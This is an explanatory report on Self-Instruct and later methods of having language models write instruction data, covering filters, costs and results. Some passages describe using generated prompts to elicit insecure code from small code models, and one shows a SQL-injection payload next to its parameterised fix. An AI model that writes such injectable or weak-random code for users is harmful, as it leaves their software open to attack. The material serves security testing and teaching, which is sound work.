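# Self-Instruct: how language models generate instruction data, and how the method is used to expose failures in code models

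## What instruction data is and why models write their own

Self-Instruct is a procedure for producing training data. A language model writes new tasks and answers from a few human examples, automatic filters remove the malformed and repetitive ones, and the model then trains on the rest. Wang, Kordi and colleagues presented it in *Self-Instruct* (December 2022) as a cheap way to get a language model to do what a user asks. Researchers have since used the same method to generate requests that make a model show a particular fault, such as writing code that an attacker can exploit.

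### What a pretrained model does with a request

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run it over a huge body of web pages and other writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at guessing the next token (a word or part of one). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this objective differs from following a user's instructions. On the web, the text after a question is often an answer, but it can also be another question or a list of quiz options.

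OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients, and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, A to D, and no answer. This is sensible as text prediction, since the question looks like part of an exam. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human demonstrations and ratings, explained the list in prose, though not quite correctly. The researchers picked the prompt to make their point, and GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time, so it could answer it but users could not rely on it to do so. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger set of tasks, where GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and kept going after the answer should have ended.

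Instruction data supply what the web text lacks, namely requests with good answers directly after them. An example has up to three parts. The instruction describes a task in ordinary language, the input is the particular material to work on, and the output is the answer. Wang and colleagues write this as M(I, X) = Y: given instruction I and input X, the model M should produce output Y. One instruction can have many input-output pairs. GPT-3 itself wrote both of these:

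| Instruction | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels. | Word = "hello" | Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2 |
| Generate a random password with at least 6 characters. | none | A Python function that adds random capital letters to a string until it holds six |

The boundary between instruction and input is not strict. "Write an essay about school safety" can be a complete instruction, or it can be split into a reusable instruction, "Write an essay about the following topic," and the input "school safety."

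Instruction tuning means training a pretrained model on such examples. The developers join the instruction and input into one prompt and train the model to predict the output. The model still predicts the next token, but in its training text a request is now always followed by an answer that ends where it should. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing datasets they had rephrased as instructions. They then tested it on types of task they had kept out of the training. Without any worked examples in the prompt, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This carry-over to unfamiliar tasks makes instruction tuning worthwhile, because nobody can write an example of everything a user might ask.

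Tuning also takes very little computing, but getting the examples was the hard part. Ouyang and colleagues report that tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 1/700 of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

### The shortage of human-written instructions in 2022

One way to get them was to ask volunteers. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected language tasks from 88 contributors, some of them students doing it as coursework. Each submission went through an automatic test and then to one or two expert reviewers, and acceptance took four to six rounds over several days on average. Crowd workers then commented on the English tasks, and one of the researchers revised the wording. This produced about five million input-output pairs but only 1,616 instructions, one per task.

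At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues instead hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose using a screening test. Their dataset for the demonstration stage had roughly 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others submitted by OpenAI's customers. OpenAI did not release the data, and a university group had no customers to collect prompts from.

Most public collections of instruction data repackaged existing research datasets, and researchers like tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues found that these two kinds of task made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also tuned GPT-3 on two public collections, Wei and colleagues' FLAN and T0. Their raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time and to those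 of the T0-tuned model 79% of the time.

Those percentages slightly overstate InstructGPT's advantage. The test prompts came from the same service as its training prompts, and it had extra training on human ratings that the other two models lacked. Against a version of GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations alone, the models trained on public data did only slightly worse. The skew was real, but the extra training on ratings probably explains much of the gap. Even in OpenAI's own set, only a tiny minority of the examples involved code.

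In the same month, two groups proposed having a model write instruction data. Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks written by them and their labmates, had GPT-3 produce some 52,000 more instructions with answers for about $600, and trained GPT-3 on the result. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) started from only 15 examples, generated a set of 240,670, and used it to train T5, an older model with 11 billion parameters.

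Honovich and colleagues estimated that those 15 examples took about an hour of human effort. That slightly understates the work, since they took the examples from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which had 88 contributors and rounds of review. They also argued that models write more varied examples than crowd workers, who have little reason to be inventive and tend to settle into predictable patterns. But the model-written examples were less reliable, and in hand-checked samples from both model-written sets, more than four in ten had something wrong with them.

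### Training data and test prompts

A generated instruction can be used for training or testing. In training, it comes with an answer that the model learns to imitate, so a bad answer does harm. In testing, the model receives only the instruction and writes its own answer, which a person or program then checks. Someone building a test set can therefore discard the generator's answers, but needs a reliable way to recognise failures.

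The password example shows how much these uses differ. The annotator for Wang and colleagues marked it valid in every field, and the function does what was requested, returning a random six-character password. But it picks the letters with Python's ordinary random-number module. The documentation for Python's *secrets* module describes the ordinary one as meant for modelling and simulation, and recommends *secrets* for passwords. The function also uses only capital letters, which leaves about 309 million possible passwords, not many for a program that guesses passwords. A model that trains on this example learns to write weak password code.

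Without its answer, however, the instruction makes a decent test prompt. It doesn't ask for insecure code, so if a model tends to answer it with insecure code anyway, it is called a vulnerability-inducing prompt. One bad answer from GPT-3 doesn't prove a tendency, because models pick their words partly at random and the next answer may be different. Testers therefore usually sample many answers to a set of prompts and measure the elicitation rate, the share of those answers that show the chosen failure. If a tester samples 20 answers to each of 50 prompts and finds the weakness in 300 of the 1,000 answers, the rate is 30%.

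Wang and colleagues used their generated instructions only for training. To test the tuned model on practical requests, they wrote 252 instructions by hand.

### The strict and the loose sense of "self"

Every version of the procedure has a seed, a generator and a target model. The seed is the human-written material that generation starts from. In the original work it was a task, but it can also be a document or a piece of code. The generator is the model that writes the new instructions or test prompts. The target model is trained on them or has to answer them.

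In strict Self-Instruct, the model that generates the data is also the model trained on it. Wang and colleagues insisted on this and described their method as distilling a model into itself, whereas distillation usually means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. So when GPT-3 improves by training on its own text, the improvement can't have come from a stronger teacher. Apart from what the 175 human-written tasks contributed, it must have come from abilities GPT-3 gained in pretraining.

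Much of what is now called Self-Instruct uses the term more loosely, with a stronger model writing instruction data for a weaker one. *Unnatural Instructions* was an early example. Its generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had already been instruction-tuned, and the data was used to train a different model. Any gain in the trained model combines its own latent ability with whatever the stronger model passed on, and the two can't be separated using the final score alone.

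Most work on insecure code also uses Self-Instruct in the loose sense, with a large general-purpose model writing the requests and a small code model answering them. This is less of a problem for testing than for training, because the answers being tested still come from the small model. But that model is tested only on the requests the large model writes, so the tests will miss any weakness those requests don't trigger.

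In this report, a "small code model" is a code-writing model with roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters, a conventional range that includes CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists both families as specialised code models, along with StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. Many experiments use models of this size because a research group can download one, sample thousands of answers from it and retrain it on modest hardware. The same survey reports that language models went from single-digit success rates to over 95% on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. HumanEval tests whether code works, so the password function would pass a test of this kind.

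### Deciding whether code is insecure

The checker is whatever decides whether an output is correct or shows the failure. It can be a test suite that runs the code, a lookup in a package registry to see if a library exists, another model acting as judge, or a person. For insecure code, it is often a static analyser, which usually reports a CWE number.

CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of kinds of software and hardware weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* has 956 entries. SQL injection, number 89, came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) and makes a good standard case. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. The weakness arises when a program builds a command by gluing a user's text into it:

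```python
# insecure: the user's text becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE itemname = '" + name + "'")

# safe: the text travels separately, as data
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE itemname = ?", (name,))
```

MITRE's entry for SQL injection, *CWE-89*, describes an attack on a program that lists the current user's items. Instead of an item's name, the attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "name" closes the text early, and the database reads everything after it as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the attacker gets everybody's items. The safe version is a parameterised query, in which the database receives the command and the user's text separately and never interprets the text as a command.

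The two lines of Python behave identically for ordinary names, so both will normally pass a test suite. A test with a customer called O'Reilly would make the insecure line fail, but the suite may not include one.

A static analyser reads code without running it. Common ones include CodeQL, Semgrep and Amazon's CodeGuru. According to MITRE's *CWE-338*, the tool typically builds a model of how data and control move through a program, then searches for risky paths from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink, where the program does something sensitive with it. In the insecure line above, the source is wherever `name` came from and the sink is the database call.

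CWE-338 covers weak random-number generators in security code, and the password function fits it well. This weakness is harder to check for than SQL injection because the same call to Python's random module is harmless in a dice game but unsafe in a password generator, so detecting it depends on what the code is for. Flagging every such call produces false positives, while flagging only calls next to a variable named "password" misses some real cases. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective against this weakness but claims only that it finds some instances.

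## The original procedure, step by step

Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to make up new instructions, decide which of them were classification tasks, and write inputs and outputs for each. Short programs then discarded unsuitable results. The pool of instructions grew from round to round, but GPT-3's parameters stayed the same because the researchers trained it only once, at the end.

In the outline below, "overlap" is ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order.

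```
pool = 175 human-written instructions

repeat until the pool is large enough:
    shown = 6 random human instructions + 2 random generated ones
    for each new instruction that GPT-3 writes after reading shown:
        if it contains no banned keyword
        and its overlap with every instruction in pool is below 0.7:
            add it to pool

for each generated instruction:
    if GPT-3 labels it a classification task:
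        GPT-3 writes the possible labels, then an input for each
    else:
        GPT-3 writes an input (if the task needs one), then the output
    remove duplicate and contradictory examples

train GPT-3 on the examples
```

Wang and colleagues' released code runs the stages as four separate scripts, so all the instructions exist before GPT-3 writes the first answer. The prompts for new instructions also contain only other instructions. A wrong answer therefore can't lead to more bad tasks, although a bad instruction can.

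### Writing new instructions

The pool begins with the 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. Their writers didn't consult existing datasets and tried to cover varied uses of a language model. Of the seeds, 25 are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a small set of labels, such as "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" for a customer's conversation with an agent. The other 150 have open answers, such as an email turning down a job offer. The choice of seeds matters because GPT-3 imitates them. When the prompt includes coding tasks, it writes more coding tasks, and examples answered with code help it answer with code.

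Each prompt starts with "Come up with a series of tasks", lists eight instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:". GPT-3 only has to continue the list, which a pretrained model does well. Generation stops at Task 16, so one call produces at most seven new instructions.

Six of the eight instructions in each prompt come from the human-written seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output. Wang and colleagues included the generated ones to promote diversity. Keeping six human-written ones also limits how far the list can drift if the generated tasks become strange.

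The three jobs used different settings:

| Job | Temperature | Top-p | Presence penalty | Longest reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Spotting classification tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Writing inputs and outputs | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 300 |

Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens, here those that together hold half of the probability. The presence penalty makes a token less likely once it has appeared. A top-p of 0.5 keeps the sampling fairly predictable, so much of the variety has to come from the penalty and from showing GPT-3 a different random set of eight instructions each time.

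### Writing inputs and outputs

The natural way to write an example is input first, then output, because a model will later see them in that order. The prompt shows GPT-3 several seed tasks with their examples, followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 then generates an input and its output. Some tasks, like converting 85 °F to Celsius, need no separate input, so GPT-3 generates only the output.

This worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence, presumably because most sentences in its pretraining text are grammatical. Most of the examples then had the same label, so a model trained on them could do well by always answering "no error".

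Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks. GPT-3 first writes the possible labels and then an input to match each one, so the grammar task gets a faulty sentence as well as a correct one. This evens out the labels, but it can also produce mislabeled examples, because GPT-3 may write an input that doesn't fit the label it has already chosen, such as a correct sentence under the label "incorrect".

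The right order depends on whether the task is classification. GPT-3 also labels each instruction as one or the other, using a prompt with 12 seed instructions marked as classification and 19 marked as not. (The prompt printed in the paper's appendix is shorter, with 7 and 12.) The prompt applies the term more loosely than "a small set of labels" suggests. It counts picking the oldest person from a list as classification, but not ranking countries by population.

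GPT-3 wrote only one or two examples for most instructions. The prompt for this stage always used the same seed tasks, and at temperature 0 a second run would have produced much the same text. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing the seed tasks at random to get more examples. The 300-token limit also matters for generating code, because a short function fits within it but most useful programs don't.

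### Filtering by word overlap

A generator that keeps continuing lists of tasks will repeat itself, so the procedure accepts a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already in the pool is below 0.7. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced this measure for comparing automatic summaries with human ones.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may stand in between. If text X has m words and text Y has n words, the score combines two fractions:

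R = LCS(X, Y) / m

P = LCS(X, Y) / n

F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

R, called recall, is the share of X's words that the common series covers, and P, called precision, is the share of Y's. The number β sets how much weight recall gets. Lin reports that the summarisation contests of the time used a very large β, which leaves only recall. For filtering instructions the usual choice is β = 1, which treats the two texts alike and reduces the formula to

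F = 2 × LCS(X, Y) / (m + n)

Suppose that the pool already contains "Write a poem about the sea", which has six words. Three possible newcomers would fare as follows:

| New instruction | Words | Shared in order | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the river | 7 | 5 | 10/13 = 0.77 | rejected |
| Write a poem about the sea for a child who loves boats | 12 | 6 | 12/18 = 0.67 | kept |
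| Compose verses describing the ocean | 5 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 | kept |

The filter compares only wording. If the pool already contains "Write a poem about the ocean", it rejects "Write a poem about the desert" but keeps "Compose verses describing the ocean", which means the same thing as the original. Later work has therefore looked for better measures of variety.

The second new instruction contains all of the old one but still passes the filter because it is much longer. The common series can't be longer than the shorter text, so if one instruction is more than about 1.86 times as long as another, F stays below 0.7 whatever the words are. A generator that pads old tasks with extra conditions can therefore fill the pool with variations, which may or may not be useful.

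The result also depends on the order in which instructions arrive. If the river poem had come first, the filter would have kept it and rejected the sea poem. The filter has to compare each new instruction with the whole pool, so building a pool of 52,000 instructions takes about 1.4 billion comparisons, not counting those for rejected instructions.

### The other filters

Wang and colleagues also removed instructions with words such as "images", "pictures" or "graphs", because GPT-3 could handle only text. They dropped exact duplicates among the examples for each instruction, as well as examples with the same input but different outputs. None of these filters checked whether an answer was correct, and many wrong answers stayed in the data.

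Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 project that adapted the procedure, published code with a fuller set of filtering rules. The code discards instructions that have three words or fewer, have more than 150 words, begin with punctuation, or contain banned words such as "file", "map" and "plot". It also discards every instruction that starts with "Write a program", because the generator kept adding the phrase to existing tasks, which made it unclear whether the model should write a program or just give the result.

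Those rules make sense for a general assistant that works with text, but they remove useful coding tasks, such as requests to read a file, search a graph or plot data. Anyone who reuses the code to generate coding tasks should change the list first.

### Training on the result

The researchers formatted the training prompts in several ways. Some prompts start with "Task:", some label the input, some end with "Output:", and the number of line breaks varies. With a single format, the model might have learned to respond properly only to requests in that exact format. The researchers also included the 175 seed tasks in the training file.

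Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/k) × Σ log p(outputᵢ | promptᵢ)

Here k is the number of examples, and p is the probability the model assigns to the whole output given the prompt. The quantity shrinks as the outputs become more probable. OpenAI's training service could also score the model on predicting the prompts, but Wang and colleagues gave that part a weight of zero, so they trained GPT-3 only to answer requests, not to write them. They ran the training data through the model twice, which cost $338.

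CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.datagen.self_instruct.self_instruct*, part of an open-source library, provides a ready-made version of the procedure. It keeps the six-to-two mix, the classification test, both orders of generation and the ROUGE-L filter. Because it works with chat models, which can follow a direct request, it asks for exactly one new task per call, in a single sentence. When the program finds no answer in the model's reply to an open task, it stores "No valid output found." as the answer, and a model trained on such entries would learn to give users that reply.

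### The size of the dataset

The run with GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, or about three million words. Classification tasks made up 22% of the instructions, compared with 14% of the seeds. About 44% of the examples had no separate input. Instructions averaged 16 words and outputs averaged 19.

More than half of the instructions had a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 with even their most similar seed, so GPT-3 was clearly doing more than copying the seeds. But ROUGE-L compares wording, so it doesn't measure how many of the tasks were new in substance. It would also count "Compose verses describing the ocean" as very different from "Write a poem about the sea".

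### How much GPT-3 improved

Wang and colleagues first tested the tuned model on tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They scored each answer by its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. Tuning raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, an early version that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The comparison still matters, though these models are long out of date, because GPT-3 nearly matched a model trained on costly human data.

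The paper's "33% absolute improvement" is a rise of 33 points in word overlap, which doesn't mean that GPT-3 solved another third of the tasks. The measure also gives a correct answer a lower score if the model keeps writing after it. If the reference answer is the single word "positive", a model that writes only "positive" scores 100, but one that adds 19 more words scores about 10. Many of the tasks are classification tasks with short answers, and the researchers list no stop sequence, a string that would cut off a reply, in their test settings. So a good part of the improvement probably came from GPT-3 learning to end its answers.

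The second test used the 252 new tasks that the researchers had written by hand. They covered areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of the people who had written the tasks rated the answers on four levels:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | valid and satisfying |
| B | acceptable, with minor flaws |
| C | relevant, but with serious errors |
| D | irrelevant or invalid |

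GPT-3 without tuning mostly failed. The version tuned on data it had generated did much better than the versions tuned on T0's data or on *Super-NaturalInstructions*. If ratings of A and B count as success, this version was only 5 percentage points behind InstructGPT-001. Two newer versions of InstructGPT did better than both.

The raters saw the answers in random order without the models' names, but they were judging their own group's method, and an untuned model's rambling is easy to recognise. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer was acceptable (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) and less well on the exact rating (0.58). The published percentages come from one of the two raters, though the other's ratings showed the same trends.

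A screenshot of the rating sheet again shows how much a rating depended on whether the model stopped after answering. One task was to complete an aphorism that begins "two things are infinite". The answer "the universe and human stupidity" got a B. Another model gave the same answer but then kept repeating a line about schooling, and got a C, which unlike a B did not count as successful. The definition of C explicitly includes valid answers followed by irrelevant text.

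Some of the tuned model's other failures were unrelated to stopping, including two answers that got a D. Asked to turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration, the model returned the sentence almost unchanged. The human reference was "David dons a derby daily." Another instruction was to write a work ticket for onboarding a new employee, and the model instead wrote an email asking a manager how the process works.

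There is little sign that the seeds exposed the model to the test tasks. The ROUGE-L score between a seed and its closest match averaged 0.34 for the 252 test instructions and 0.21 for *Super-NaturalInstructions*. One instruction, "answer the following question", appeared in both the seeds and the 252 test instructions, but with different questions.

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on smaller samples of the data, starting with the 175 seeds. On the 252 tasks, performance improved with more data up to about 16,000 instructions, then almost levelled off. At the same price per instruction, those 16,000 would have cost around $180, compared with $600 for the full set. On *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the gains levelled off much earlier, after hundreds of instructions. Better answers to the same instructions brought a further gain, so by then the number of tasks was no longer the main problem.

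### What the training added

GPT-3 had no stronger model to learn from, so it must have relied mostly on what it had learned in pretraining. Before tuning, it needed worked examples of other tasks in the prompt to write its answers, but afterwards it did not. The simplest explanation is that tuning taught it to answer what it was asked and then stop.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this idea by removing parts of instruction tuning. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, on 1,030 instructions with their answers, and another on only the answers, with a blank in place of each instruction. A judging model compared the two copies' replies to new requests. If the copies had been equally good, each would have won half the time.

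The copy trained on answers alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, while Llama-2-7B with no tuning won 2.4%. Nothing in the trained copy's data showed which answer belongs to which request, so Llama must have learned to match them before tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested this directly and found that untuned Llama gave a request's own answer a higher probability than an answer to some other request in 80.4% of cases. After instruction tuning the figure was 77.4%, so tuning hadn't improved the matching. Untuned Llama fails because another kind of continuation, such as a further question, is more probable than either answer.

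They then tried to get the same effect without training, by changing Llama's word probabilities according to three handwritten rules. One slowly raised the chance of ending the text, one penalised repetition, and one made fixed changes to the probabilities of 15 words. The resulting win rate of 24.4% strongly supports the idea that stopping and a few habits of style matter a great deal. But it is well below 43.3%, so a model learns something from good answers that the three rules don't provide.

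Even training on narrow data can make a model follow instructions to some extent. Llama won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 16.9% after training only on short Python programs, and it would still write a recipe when asked for one. Training on chess games did not help, with a win rate of 2.1%. Llama's developers may have mixed instruction data into its pretraining, which would make these results less surprising, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any. The copy of OLMo-7B trained only on answers won 43.7% of comparisons.

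According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and later training mostly brings it to the surface. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as the dominant view and cites evidence that forcing new facts into a model during fine-tuning makes it fabricate more. This is a reason not to rely on instruction tuning to teach a model new material, such as a programming library it has never seen.

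Critics object that if the ability were already there, a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, and often they don't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the matter by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with parameters θ, as

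C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program's length includes any training examples, prompt text or extra parameters it needs. Olmo3-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.2% on school mathematics problems with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6%. On a test of instruction following, the models reached their best scores with programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes, far smaller than the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

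These lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program might exist that nobody has found. That strengthens the case that adaptation takes little information. But the critics are right that the last few points can take a lot of information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't get much beyond 78.4% on the mathematics problems even with their largest programs, and they suspect that going further would take considerably more. Their definition includes the target score δ because a little data may be enough for good performance but not for the best.

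The results for GPT-3 fit this account better than they fit the claim that tuning only teaches a model to answer and then stop. If that were all it taught, a few hundred examples should have been enough for both tests. They were enough for *Super-NaturalInstructions*, but performance on the 252 practical tasks kept improving up to 16,000 instructions. Perhaps the wider range of requests helped GPT-3 to recognise what each one called for, such as a list, a letter or a piece of code. The experiment can't separate that from a real gain in skill.

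### The limits that its authors stated

If the abilities come from pretraining, the method should work best on what pretraining covered well. Wang and colleagues wrote that the gains may be concentrated in tasks that are common in the pretraining text, and that the method may be brittle with unusual or creative instructions. They didn't sort their test tasks by rarity, so their results don't show whether this is true. For rarely used programming languages or libraries, the generator may produce few tasks and poor answers.

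The Self-Instruct paper also suggests that the method might work best with large models, which would put it out of reach of groups without much computing power. The paper tests it only on GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The Llama experiments show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to follow instructions from very little data, but that model trained on an existing dataset. Writing thousands of usable tasks and answers itself is harder for a model of that size.

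Their last concern was bias. GPT-3's output goes back into its prompts and later into its training, so a social stereotype that GPT-3 already tends to produce could become more frequent. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened, but they did see a milder form of the problem in the labels, which they still found hard to balance after introducing the output-first order.

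## Choosing the generator and the seeds

Anyone building an instruction dataset first has to choose a model to write the examples and the material it will start from. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write its own training data, starting from tasks they had written by hand. Within a few months other groups were using stronger models as generators, and they soon began to replace the handwritten tasks with existing instructions, real code and web pages.

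### A stronger model as the generator

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) kept the 175 seed tasks but used a different generator, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was already instruction-tuned. They used the 52,000 examples it generated to train LLaMA 7B, a much smaller pretrained model from Meta. The data cost less than $500, partly because the program asked for 20 instructions per call, and the training cost less than $100.

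Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's on the practical tasks that Wang and colleagues had written for testing, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, but the test was small. Alpaca's answers were typically short, like text-davinci-003's, and the small model had clearly picked up the stronger one's style. But it probably hadn't picked up all of its knowledge. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974.

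Code Alpaca, another project from 2023, did the same for programming. It started from 21 coding tasks and used GPT-3.5 to write 20,000 pairs for less than $200. Several later datasets built on these pairs, so they also derive from those 21 tasks.

After these two projects, Self-Instruct was mostly used for distillation. A stronger model can follow a direct request for new tasks, and its answers are more often right. The main objection was legal. OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and *Stanford Alpaca* allows only non-commercial use of its dataset. Open-weight generators have reduced this problem but not removed it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on data that NVIDIA generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Anyone who releases a model trained on that data must meet requirements in both the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

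### The model's own output

Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, went back to having a model write its own training data. Earlier attempts to do this for code had given worse results than training on human-written pairs. The researchers thought the original procedure lacked two things, control over the variety of tasks and a check on the answers. Their version has five steps:

1. They collected five million documented Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of openly licensed code, and kept 250,000. They removed functions that failed a type check, had poor documentation, nearly duplicated others or appeared in benchmarks.
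2. The model lists the programming concepts in each function, such as pattern matching or data type conversion.
3. From those concepts, and a randomly chosen difficulty and type of program, the model writes a new task.
4. The model writes several answers to the task, each with its own tests.
5. A program runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. It discards the answers that fail and picks one of the others at random.

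The main run used CodeQwen1.5-7B, a pretrained code model, and produced 74,000 examples. The researchers tested models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests, and gave each model one attempt per problem. Training on its own data raised CodeQwen's score from 45.7% to 67.1%. Training on OctoPack, a set of human-written code changes and their descriptions, raised it only to 50.6%. On recent competition problems, the gain from its own data was much smaller, from 19.3% to 22.4%. The instruction-tuned version made by CodeQwen's developers scored 77.7% on HumanEval+, but they hadn't disclosed how they made it.

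The researchers then tested the execution filter in a smaller run with 37,000 seeds. Only 24% of randomly chosen answers passed the tests that CodeQwen had written for them. Training on passing answers gave a score of 65.2%, compared with 61.6% for random answers, even when the random set was nearly twice as large. Training only on failing answers still gave 57.9%, far above the untuned model. Some of those answers may have been correct, since the tests can be wrong, and the model can learn what form an answer should take even from a faulty program.

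They also ran the whole procedure with models of 3 to 33 billion parameters and trained each on data from the others. These are some of the HumanEval+ scores, in per cent:

| Model trained | Before tuning | On data from the next-stronger model | On its own data | On the best data from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
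| StarCoder2-15B | 37.8 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 44.5 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 62.2 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 45.7 | none stronger | 65.2 | 59.1 |

Each model learned more from its own data than from data written by the model with the next-higher score before tuning. Wei, Cassano and colleagues conclude that a model learns best from text resembling what it would write itself, unless the alternative comes from a much better model. But HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, each worth 0.6 points, so these differences amount to between two and six problems.

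The last two rows are more convincing. DeepSeek-Coder-33B and CodeQwen1.5-7B were almost equally good before tuning, and each did better when tuned on its own data than on the other's, by six problems for DeepSeek-Coder and ten for CodeQwen. If one model had generated better data, both should have improved more with that data.

A strong generator mattered more for the smallest model. StarCoder2-3B solved 11 more problems after training on DeepSeek-Coder's data than after training on its own. Someone training a model of this size should probably use a much stronger generator if the licence allows it.

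CodeQwen scored 65.9% after training on answers from GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, which answered each instruction from the main run once. Training on its own answers gave 67.1%, a difference of two problems. But only CodeQwen's answers had gone through the execution filter, and without that filter they gave 61.6% in the smaller run. So training on filtered answers from a 7-billion-parameter model can work about as well as training on unfiltered answers from a far stronger one. The researchers didn't try GPT-4o's answers with the filter, which might well have done best.

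The reasons for using a model's own data mostly don't apply to test prompts, because a tester discards the generator's answers. The generator only has to write clear, realistic requests, and a stronger model usually does this better.

### A pretrained model or a chat model

Both Self-Instruct and SelfCodeAlign used pretrained models, which need examples in the prompt (SelfCodeAlign used 21). Such models are also sensitive to the form of the prompt. When the SelfCodeAlign researchers skipped the list of concepts and had CodeQwen write a task directly from a piece of code, the final score fell from 65.2% to 59.8%. They think such prompts differ too much from CodeQwen's pretraining text.

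A chat model needs less preparation because a builder can simply ask it for a task, but its habits show up in the data it generates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the open model OLMo 2, reports that some of the generated instructions mentioned the date at which a model's knowledge ends. The developers linked these instructions to models that invented such dates and began answers with "As an AI language model". They removed the instructions from later versions of the data.

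### What the generator starts from

The seed largely determines what the generated tasks are about. Suppose a builder wants a task about finding an item in a shop's database. These invented examples show how the main schemes could arrive at one:

| Scheme | What the generator receives | A task it could write |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks | A few handwritten coding tasks, such as "Sort a list of names" | Write a Python function that finds an item in a database by name. |
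| Evol-Instruct | The task above and a request to make it harder | Write a Python function that finds an item in a database by name, ignoring capital letters, and returns at most 20 results. |
| OSS-Instruct | The line `conn = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")` | Build a stock-keeping program for a small shop that lets staff search for items by name. |
| SelfCodeAlign | The concepts "database query" and "text matching", with the labels "easy" and "function" | Write a function that returns all products whose names contain a given word. |
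| Instruction backtranslation | A passage from a web tutorial on searching a database table | How do I look up an item by name in SQLite? |
| InverseCoder | A finished function that looks up an item by name | Write a function that returns every row of the items table with a given name. |
| Magpie | Only the marker that opens a user's turn | My search fails when an item's name has an apostrophe in it. How do I fix this? |

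In instruction backtranslation and InverseCoder, the answer already exists and the generator writes only the request. In the other schemes, a model writes both.

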